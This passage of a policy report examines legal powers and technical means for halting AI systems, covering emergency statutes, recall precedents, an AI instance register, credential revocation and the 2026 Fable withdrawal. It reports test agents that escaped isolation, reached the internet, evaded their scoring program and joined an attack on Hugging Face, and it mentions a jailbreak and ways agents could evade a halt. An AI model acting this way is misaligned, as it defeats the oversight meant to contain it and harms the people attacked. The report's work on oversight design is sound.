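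Of these laws, California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a halt. It requires certain systems to mark the images, video and audio they generate. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered its system so that it can no longer do this, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system, but everyone else's copies can keep running. The thirteen laws on companion chatbots require an operator to refer a user who talks about suicide to crisis services, but don't require it to end the conversation even then.

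The Federal Trade Commission has issued stronger orders under ordinary consumer law. In 2021 it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete a face-recognition model trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2024 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. An American agency can therefore stop a particular use of AI, but only one company at a time. In both cases the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had made the required deletions.

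### Emergency powers in the United States

The President has much broader powers under general emergency statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the most promising of these for ordering a halt. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the President can prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. One order can cover a class of companies or transactions.

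The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. An attack on hospitals by a foreign intelligence service using hijacked American AI agents would probably qualify. If an American company's agents escaped from its own test, the threat would not qualify unless the government could find a foreign cause. A foreign party must also have an interest in the property. The government has long read "any interest" broadly, and the largest AI companies have foreign customers and investors, but it would struggle to find a foreign interest in a scheduling agent that a Texas hospital runs on its own machines.

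The Act also bars the President from regulating "informational materials", which is partly why two federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. This exception would probably protect chatbots, whose answers look a lot like information, better than more dangerous systems, such as agents that move money or change patient records.

The government has used this Act against software that was already running. In 2024 the Department of Commerce, acting under rules based on the Act, banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating it for American customers. People could still legally use copies they had already installed. A ban on providing the service would work much better for an AI model that runs on its provider's servers, because customers have no copy to keep using.

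A court might also refuse to uphold an order as broad as a general halt. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't authorize tariffs. A halt fits the text better than tariffs do, because the Act lets the President prohibit the use of foreign-linked property. But after that ruling, the government could not count on judges to accept a use of the Act that Congress never considered.

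The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a weaker basis. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The Department of Commerce's allocation rules let it prohibit the use of particular facilities. Officials could therefore try to close data centres to AI agents. The Act's definition of national defence would help them because it includes protecting critical infrastructure.

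But allocation is meant for shortages, when the military or emergency services can't otherwise get what they need. If attackers had disabled part of the country's computing capacity, the government could plausibly reserve the rest for defence and hospitals, which would stop many agents as a side effect. An allocation whose only purpose was to leave computers idle would be much harder to justify. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

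Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 would let the President shut down more than either of these. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the President can close facilities for wire communication. No president has used this power on the internet. Using it to stop AI agents would mean shutting down networks, so hospitals would lose telephone service as well as AI.

Without a statute, the President would have only a weak legal basis for ordering a halt. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

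### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, and Sobel's proposed power was only an amendment to a bill. But the government has somewhat more power to act than Sobel told the Commons. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the King make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay.

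The Act's broad definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by causing loss of life or by disrupting communications, transport, health services or supplies of money or energy. Agents attacking banks or hospitals could easily meet this definition. The emergency can also be "about to occur", so ministers would not have to wait for the harm to happen.

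Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. They can confiscate property and prohibit specified activities, with or without compensation. Ministers could in principle ban the operation of AI agents nationwide, or order data centres to stop running them. Of the laws in these six jurisdictions, this one comes closest to authorizing a general halt, although it doesn't mention AI.

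Ministers could make emergency regulations only if they were necessary and urgent, existing law was inadequate, and each provision was proportionate to the emergency. A court could strike the regulations down, because they rank below an Act of Parliament and ministers must comply with the Human Rights Act. A ban on everyone's agents would be more likely to survive a challenge if officials couldn't yet tell whose agents were attacking.

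The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both Houses haven't approved them, although ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, which may not worry the managers of a foreign company with no staff in Britain.

Nobody knows how well this would work. The government didn't use these emergency powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act. Officials would also have to write the regulations during the emergency unless they had a draft ready. That draft would have to define what counts as an AI agent and specify who must switch it off.

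### Whether missing authority kept harmful systems running

Perez also studied past incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often harmful systems were stopped and what was missing when they weren't. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026 without seeing the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance or by personal judgment, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

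In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. This figure includes accidents that were over before anyone could have given an order. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's rules this does not count as a stop, because the harm was already complete.

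The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies chose to stop it in 76, governments ordered it stopped in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud companies cut it off in 34, and automatic technical controls stopped it in 32. Officials stopped the system in about one in twenty of all incidents.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. A stop was also possible in the other 632, but Perez found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126.

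Those 506 cases support new powers less strongly than they seem to, because the number depends heavily on one rule. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority, because the victims mainly lacked a right to have the content taken down. Both language models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those counted as technical gaps instead, on the view that nobody can reliably screen out such content, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. The right missing in these cases, to have content such as a fake video removed, is also very different from a power to halt an AI system.

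The result for agentic systems is nearly the reverse, with the technical means to stop missing in 30 of these cases and the legal authority in only 5. In cases of physical harm, the technical means were missing in 51 and the legal authority in 13. These figures are the evidence for Perez's proposed duty to maintain the means to stop. Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often than simpler tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%.

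There are other reasons for caution. The database contains only incidents that somebody reported, so a system that its operator switched off in time would probably never appear in it. The two language models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they matched on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had given the same answer and found that 5 needed correcting.

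There is especially little evidence on software agents. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technical means to stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. Giving a driverless car better sensors so that it notices pedestrians is a different problem from shutting down an agent that has copied itself to another server.

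## What a register of AI instances would have to contain

A regulator with clear power to halt all AI instances in the country would still have to find them. Regulators of aircraft and cars have an easier version of this problem, and in 2019 and 2023 they stopped or restricted whole fleets already in use.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same type crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing another 157. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its four other MAX planes that day.

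Regulators took longer, starting with China, which ordered its airlines on 11 March to ground their 96 MAX planes by six that evening. Indonesia followed nine hours later. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) affirmed that the plane was airworthy. The European Union, Britain, India, Australia and Singapore grounded it on 12 March, while Canada's transport minister said he would still fly on one. He banned it the next day, and so did the FAA, a decision that Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described as a retreat from its earlier position. By 18 March airlines had stopped flying all 387 planes, which had been making about 8,600 flights a week.

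The FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes had the same cause. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, a news report on a later inspector general's investigation, says that FAA officials "expressed frustration" with foreign regulators for acting before they had data linking the accidents. On 13 March the FAA received evidence from the wreckage and from better satellite tracking, but it showed only similarities that made a shared cause possible. The planes did share a fault, so the regulators who had acted on less evidence were right.

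The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred American airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere, even between two foreign cities, and barred everyone else, including foreign airlines, from flying it in US territory. The order applied based on the plane's model, operator and location, regardless of where the plane was registered. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) needed two instruments to impose similar restrictions. One suspended MAX flights in Europe, and the other, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), stopped foreign airlines from flying the plane into, within or out of the EU.

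About thirty MAX planes were over the United States when the order came. They could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA also allowed special permits for airlines to fly planes without passengers to storage or repair. These permits didn't bind other countries. In June 2019 Germany refused to let an empty Norwegian MAX cross its airspace on the way from Málaga to Stockholm, and the plane landed in France instead.

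The fines were small, at most $13,333 a flight for a small business and $1,466 for a pilot. But a pilot could also lose their licence, and an airline could lose the certificate it needs to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The order had no expiry date and lasted until November 2020.

By then investigators had traced the crashes to software that could push the plane's nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor reading. To correct this, the FAA (2020) issued a directive that set conditions for each plane's return to service. ch-aviation, an airline news service, lists new flight-control and display software, revised manuals, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a readiness flight. The FAA also had to approve each American airline's revised pilot training.

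The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the ban immediately for newly certified planes and for foreign-registered planes in American airspace, but existing American planes needed repairs before they could fly again. If a foreign regulator didn't require an equally safe fix, the FAA could restrict that country's planes. Other regulators made their own decisions. EASA approved the plane's return in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

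### Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver, with immediate effect. The department considered the cars unsafe for public use and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

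California's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't have to identify individual cars, because Cruise ran the whole fleet. One order to the company took all its driverless cars off the state's roads, though Cruise could still test cars there with a safety driver at the wheel. The order had no force in Texas or Arizona, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. It never restarted the driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

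In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had investigated Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, for more than two years and concluded that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but accepted the recall, and sent the fix to the cars over the internet.

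An AI company could update its model in much the same way, but Tesla's update added warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention rather than switching Autopilot off. Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was good enough, partly because updated cars had crashed and drivers could easily reverse some of the changes. The number of updated cars is therefore poor evidence that the danger has gone, and so would be the number of halted instances.

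### What aircraft and cars have that software lacks

An aircraft can't copy itself, and it has a manufacturer's serial number and a registration mark on its body. International law allows it to be registered in only one country at a time. It also needs runways, fuel and permission to fly, so an unregistered airliner would soon attract attention. Every modern car has its own identification number, which lets a manufacturer list exactly which cars a recall covers.

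A user can start a thousand AI instances in seconds for very little money. A bank that receives their payment requests may be unable to tell them apart. The operator can also delete an instance and start it elsewhere under another name. The register would then list an instance that no longer exists and omit its replacement.

The 737 MAX order stopped one aircraft model, and the Cruise order stopped one company's fleet. American aviation came closest to a general halt on 11 September 2001, when the FAA ordered all civilian aircraft over the country to land, and about 4,500 did. That order applied to aircraft by location and needed no register, because controllers could see most of the planes on radar and talk to their pilots. No comparable system exists for locating AI instances, so a register would have to locate them as well.

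### What should count as one entry

A register could have an entry for each model version, each deployment (one organisation's use of a system for a particular purpose), each agent or each running process. This choice determines how many entries the register has and how much stops when a regulator suspends one.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example handles 2,000 claims a day. For each claim, a main agent starts five helpers for tasks such as checking documents and looking for fraud. Each of the six agents runs for four minutes.

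| Unit | The insurer's entries | What stops when one entry is suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1, shared with the provider's other customers | Every customer's instances of that version |
| Deployment | 1 | All the insurer's claims agents |
| Agent | 6, one for each role | One role, across all claims |
| Running process | 12,000 a day | One four-minute task |

Registering every process would add 4.4 million entries a year for this one insurer, although on average only about 33 would be running at once. Software could create the entries automatically, but no official could check them. A suspicious process would usually have finished before a regulator picked it out.

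A register that listed only model versions would be short but too crude, because the regulator could not stop the insurer's agents without also stopping those of a hospital that uses the same model. Listing each agent is a possible compromise, but agents are hard to define. If the insurer copies its fraud checker, gives the copy a different memory and runs both, it is unclear whether it has one agent or two.

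The deployment seems the best unit for a public register, because one organisation is responsible for it and it lasts long enough for an official to act on. The insurer's software would give each process within the deployment its own identifier and keep a private log. A regulator could then suspend the whole deployment, or tell the insurer to stop one process and its helpers. The identifiers could follow the pattern Chan and colleagues suggest, in which one part identifies the system and another the particular instance.

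Agents that start other agents are harder to trace and stop when the sub-agents run at different companies. Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent creates many sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, and has them make phone calls. If each sub-agent's identifier links back to the original agent, investigators can trace any one fraudulent call to that agent. Without those links, a company could stop the sub-agents it hosts while the original agent went on creating more elsewhere.

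### What each entry should record

An entry has to let a regulator decide whether a deployment should stop, contact someone who can stop it, and check whether it has stopped. The table shows a possible entry for the insurer.

| Field | Invented entry | Use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CL-20481 | Connects credentials, logs and complaints to this deployment |
| Responsible person | The insurer, with a named director | Receives the order and answers for compliance |
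| Model version | Version 3.1 of a provider's model | Lets an order cover one faulty model |
| Hosting location | Dublin, with a backup in Frankfurt | Shows which cloud companies to call if the insurer doesn't answer |
| Permissions | Read claims, send email, pay up to €5,000 | Lets an order cover agents that can move money and spare others |
| Halt contact | A staffed duty desk, last tested on 3 September | Carries out the order and confirms it |
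| Links and status | Uses a document-checking agent from another firm; active | Shows which other agents to stop and whether the deployment may run |

The permissions field makes narrower halts possible. If attackers found a way to make agents send fraudulent payments, the regulator could suspend payment permissions for every registered deployment without stopping its other work.

The halt contact is only useful if it works at any hour. A regulator could test this by sending practice orders without warning and recording how long each operator takes to stop a harmless test process. These drills would reveal problems, such as an email address that nobody reads, before an emergency.

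Entries can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI occasionally released new versions of GPT-4 but by April 2024 had not updated the model's original system card, the document describing its properties and risks. If the insurer's provider replaced version 3.1, the insurer might not notice. Providers should therefore have to report version changes directly to the register.

### From entry to revocation

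The insurer would register its deployment before connecting the agents to real customers or money. The registry would confirm who the insurer is, test the halt contact and issue the identifier. Each new process would then start under that entry automatically.

A register needs rules for copies, because otherwise an operator could register one agent and run a hundred others under its name. Chan and colleagues propose that when a conversation splits in two, each branch should get a new identifier linked to the original conversation. An instance that a user saves and reloads would keep its identifier, so that its history stays attached. A group of agents working as a unit would get a new identifier linked to its members' identifiers. A fine-tuned model, which someone has trained further for a particular use, would count as a new system because the extra training can change how it behaves.

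These rules depend on the company noticing the change, which Chan and colleagues concede it sometimes can't do. For example, a user can run a program that combines the answers of two hosted instances, and neither instance's host would see that a third system exists. A user can also avoid an ancestor link by copying the text of an old conversation into a new one.

If the insurer sold its claims business, the buyer would have to accept responsibility before the transfer took effect. The registry would issue new credentials to the buyer and cancel the old ones so that the seller could not keep acting in the buyer's name. The registry should keep the old entry after the deployment closes, so that investigators can consult it if they later find a payment or message from that deployment.

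Suspension and revocation should be separate steps. A suspended deployment could return under the same entry once it met the regulator's conditions, as the 737 MAX did. Revocation would end the entry permanently, and the operator would have to apply for a new one.

### How credential revocation works

Credentials turn an entry in the register into something that can stop an action. For the insurer's agents, the process could work as follows:

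1. The insurer's system starts a process, which creates a secret key. The system then asks an approved issuer for a credential tied to that key.
2. The issuer checks that the deployment's status is active. It signs a statement that gives the identifier, the permissions and an expiry time ten minutes away.
3. The process sends its payment request to the bank with the credential, and signs the request with its secret key.
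4. The bank checks both signatures, the expiry time and the permissions, and then makes the payment.
5. When the regulator orders a halt, the registry changes the status to suspended. The issuer refuses all further credentials, and those already issued expire within ten minutes.

A thief who copies a credential can't use it without the secret key. Because credentials expire quickly, the regulator doesn't have to find every copy. If processes renew at evenly spread times, the average credential has five minutes left when the halt order arrives. A helper's credential should never last longer or carry wider permissions than its parent's. Otherwise, an agent could get around a halt by handing its work to a helper.

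An agent that is emptying accounts could still take a lot in ten minutes, so the issuer could also publish a list of revoked credentials for the bank to check before each payment. The bank would then need a rule for when the list is unavailable. For years, most web browsers accepted the certificate that proves a website's identity if the server that listed revoked certificates didn't respond, so an attacker who could block the check could keep using a revoked one. For a halt to work, the bank has to refuse large payments when it can't check the list, even though an ordinary fault at the issuer would then stop legitimate payments too.

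Shorter credential lifetimes make the system more fragile. A million instances renewing every ten minutes would need about 1,700 credentials a second, and renewing every minute would need ten times as many. If one issuer served every instance and failed, they would all lose access within minutes. Several issuers could share the load if they all used the same suspension list.

An agent that loses its credentials can still run, delete files on its own server or attack systems that don't require credentials. Only the operator, the host or a control such as a chip licence can stop it from running.

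### Why services must refuse unregistered instances

Revocation makes a registered agent look like one that was never registered. If a bank serves agents without credentials, a suspended agent can stop presenting its own and keep operating. The halt would then affect only agents that continued to identify themselves.

Chan and colleagues recommend that instances without identifiers should still have access to services, perhaps with limits on how often they can use financial ones. That is reasonable for their aim of experimenting with identifiers, but it could let many instances keep operating through a halt. A compromise is to require registration only for actions that can do serious harm. A bank could refuse payments from unregistered agents, and a phone company could refuse their calls, while a library could still let them search its catalogue. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a requirement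 could make sense for large transactions and contact with humans.

Services would also have to recognise agents that pretend to be people. An agent that controls its user's browser can log in with the user's password and look much like the user. A bank could ask for a fingerprint or other evidence that a human is present before large payments. This would annoy customers, and it wouldn't stop an agent that persuaded its user to provide the fingerprint.

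Gaps in the register can leave more instances running than failures of the halt itself do. Suppose that 1,000,000 instances are running in a country, operators have registered 90% of them, and a halt works on 98% of the registered ones. The halt stops 882,000 instances and leaves 118,000 running. Of those, 100,000 were never registered and 18,000 were registered but did not stop.

| Case | Registered | Halt works on | Instances still running |
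|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 98% | 118,000 |
| Halt never fails | 90% | 100% | 100,000 |
| More operators register | 99% | 98% | 29,800 |

Stopping every registered instance would halt only 18,000 more, while raising registration to 99% would halt 88,200 more. The regulator might not realise this, because its records would show 882,000 of 900,000 instances stopped, a success rate of 98%, and would omit the 100,000 unregistered ones.

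If services refused unregistered instances, that would reduce the damage without increasing registration. If 80,000 of the 100,000 unregistered instances needed a bank, phone company or other service that turned them away, they would keep running but could not do what their operators wanted. In the original example, that would leave 38,000 instances both running and able to act.

### Existing and proposed registers

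Article 71 of the EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for a public database of high-risk systems. Under Article 49, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses must register themselves and the system before selling it, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. Each entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, the countries where it is available and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it.

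If 500 employers used the same recruitment system, the database would hold one entry for it, from the provider, and would not record where its copies run. The database also gives nobody the power to suspend a system, so an authority would have to use the Act's separate powers over individual systems. It will probably contain little before December 2027 because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

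Since 2022, China has required providers to file recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They have ten working days after launching a service to file their name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. The 2023 rules extend this duty to generative AI services with the same kind of influence. Regulators can cancel a filing that a provider obtained by deception. The filings cover algorithms and services, and don't show how many instances are running.

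New York's law on the most powerful models will create a register of the largest developers. A regulator could use it to see which companies to contact, but each company would have to supply the rest of the information needed for a register of AI instances.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a register that comes much closer to covering agents. His *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would let people choose agents to shop, post and manage accounts for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent could use a platform's special interface. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

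The draft registers providers rather than their agents, but a person who runs an agent for his own use also counts as a provider. Providers could register by declaring that they meet the rules, and the FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. A dishonest provider might therefore operate for months before anyone examined it closely.

Some of the draft's technical provisions would be useful for a halt. Federal standards-setters would identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for revoking its authority in real time. An agent would have to record its actions as it took them. It could not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific permission, and that system would owe the user the same duties.

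The draft bill's powers to stop agents are weaker. The FTC could deregister a provider for breaching its duties, but the draft describes no emergency procedure. Platforms may refuse agents from unregistered providers but are not required to. Deregistering a large provider could also cut off millions of harmless shopping agents along with the faulty ones. To support a halt, the bill would need an emergency suspension power, a duty on platforms to enforce it and a way to suspend one deployment at a time. Even then, it would cover agents acting for consumers but miss most of those working inside companies.

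*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Drake submitted it as an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not endorsed it. Competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their credentials, while one global registry would ensure that no identity appeared twice. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity would need its own physical security device, so nobody could create identities in bulk with a script. Software-only agents could still join at a clearly labelled lower level.

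Under one of Drake's design principles, "No Administrative Identity Kill Switch", no one running the system could revoke or erase an agent's identity. If the governing body suspended a registrar, that registrar's agents could move to another. Drake argues that a register should only identify agents, leaving banks and other services to decide whether to trust them. Permanent identities would help investigators and prevent an official from erasing an agent's history. A government could still run a separate suspension list and require services to check it. The physical devices suit long-lived agents much better than helpers that last four minutes, which would presumably have to act under their parent's identity.

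| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What it registers or identifies | Who can suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | In law; high-risk rules start in December 2027 | AI systems | Authorities, under separate powers |
| Chinese filings | In force | Algorithms and services | Regulators, mainly under separate powers |
| New York's law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers | No one |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill in committee | Agent providers | The FTC can deregister providers; platforms may refuse agents |
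| Drake's proposal | Individual IETF draft | An agent's lasting identity | No one; services may refuse it |
| Chan and colleagues' proposal | Research paper | Instances | The company running the instance; services may block it |

Only Chan and colleagues propose identifying individual instances, and they would rely on companies to stop them. In their example, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. Each forum could cancel the agent's access, but the agent could move to other forums. With an identifier, several forums could report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down. A regulator would have a role only if a law created one.

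### What a register would have done in the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to find the source of an agent's actions. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board, reached the open internet and tried to evade the program scoring them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked.

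When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, described a single system, but the August reports described instead hundreds of agents acting together.

A register of commercial deployments would probably not have contained these agents, because OpenAI was testing them internally. Even if it had, the four-day search for their source might have taken just as long, because an agent that breaks in through a security flaw doesn't identify itself.

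Recording hosting locations would have given Hugging Face a better chance of learning whose agents attacked it. Its logs presumably contained the network addresses the attack came from. Public records show which organisation holds a block of addresses, but often that is a cloud company renting machines to thousands of customers. If cloud companies had been required to link each address to a registered deployment and its halt contact, Hugging Face could have sent them the addresses and asked whose agents were using them. The agents could still have routed the attack through other people's computers, as human attackers do.

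The law would also have to cover internal tests in which agents have dangerous abilities. OpenAI could have registered this test as a single deployment without revealing its details. An order to halt that deployment would have covered all 1,200 agents, including the roughly 500 that hadn't joined the attack. Halting those 500 as well seems acceptable, because stopping an agent in a test does little harm, and halting every agent would have been quicker than sorting through 70,000 messages to identify the 700 that had joined.

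A register can also lead officials to the wrong agent. Chan and colleagues warn that if identifiers are easy to fake, an attacker's agent can pose as someone else's. In an emergency, officials might then halt a hospital's agents while the attacker's kept running. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

A register of everyone's AI agents could be used to track what people do. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites. If an assistant gave the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a political party, they could combine what they knew about its user. A government could also force companies to reveal who the user was.

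Much of this information is unnecessary for a halt. The public register needs to name the insurer but not its customers, and a bank needs to know only that a credential is valid and permits the payment. An agent could give each service a different identifier, and only the issuer could link them. Law enforcement could then be required to get a warrant to learn the user's name. The issuer would be a tempting target for thieves and governments, so it should delete the links after a fixed period. Deleting them early would protect users but make slow investigations harder.

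Registration would cost an insurer little compared with building the agents. It would be a bigger burden for a student who connects a model to her email, and she would probably ignore the requirement. A sensible rule would exempt agents with few permissions and make registration automatic for most of the others. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to websites, shows that such automation can work on a large scale. Website owners once had to buy certificates and install them by hand, but now software often obtains and installs them automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own models, who might otherwise lose access to services or have to go through a large AI company.

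Automatic registration can't include a careful human check, so it would have to grant only limited permissions. The student's agent could read and draft email as soon as she registered it. An agent could not make large payments until someone had verified its operator and tested its halt contact.

Criminals will evade any register. They can leave their agents off it, register in a more lenient country, or steal or borrow credentials. Chan and colleagues compare borrowing to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. A registered agent could make a purchase for an unregistered one, and the shop would see nothing unusual. The lender would risk losing access if someone traced the purchase. That risk should discourage businesses that depend on their agents, but it would matter much less to someone who had recently registered a company just to lend its credentials.

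A register of AI deployments would be useful against accidents, faulty models and hijacked agents whose owners want to cooperate. An operator who is deliberately attacking people will not respond to a halt request sent to the registered contact, so the regulator would have to rely on banks, phone companies and cloud companies to cut off the operator's services.

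## Whether a halt can be confined to one jurisdiction

A company obeying a halt order may have to stop more than the order covers. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two AI models, and their provider, Anthropic, withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The effect of a 2023 Italian order against ChatGPT was much more closely confined to Italy, because OpenAI could tell roughly where its users were.

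### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days, mostly from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. According to a source at the company,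 they gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not describe.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Fable's users had lost access.

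Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Even checking passports would not have been enough to identify foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, the term includes companies incorporated outside the United States but excludes foreigners who are lawful residents. A German with permanent residence in Texas could therefore have kept using Fable, while an American using the account of a company incorporated in London probably could not have.

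It isn't clear that officials wanted a limited halt. On Friday afternoon they had asked Anthropic to take both models down completely. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Export law may have been the quickest way to get a full withdrawal. The episode is therefore good evidence that an order limited by nationality can cut off access for everyone, but weaker evidence that a government trying to spare its own citizens would fail.

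### The dispute over the danger

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave a fuller defence, summarized in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

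Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. In its own later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable, and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Some outsiders agreed with the company. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she said that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

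If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost little from the withdrawal because they could use models still on sale, including Anthropic's older ones.

Anthropic also conceded a good deal. It thinks that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find one that defeats most of a model's safeguards. Its first statement mentioned only the flaws the model had identified, but its 30 June statement also acknowledged the attack code. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process, which is close to the position of those who support a statutory halt power.

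### Whether using a model counts as an export

When Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the government had not published its legal basis. He thought Commerce had probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. Bloomberg confirmed this the next day by publishing the letter.

The provisions cited for Lutnick's order fit it badly. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. The other is a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert cited by Reuters said Commerce had never used that power.

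A more basic difficulty is that export law controls the transfer of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from Commerce's export-control agency, which advised that renting out computing capacity was not covered because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

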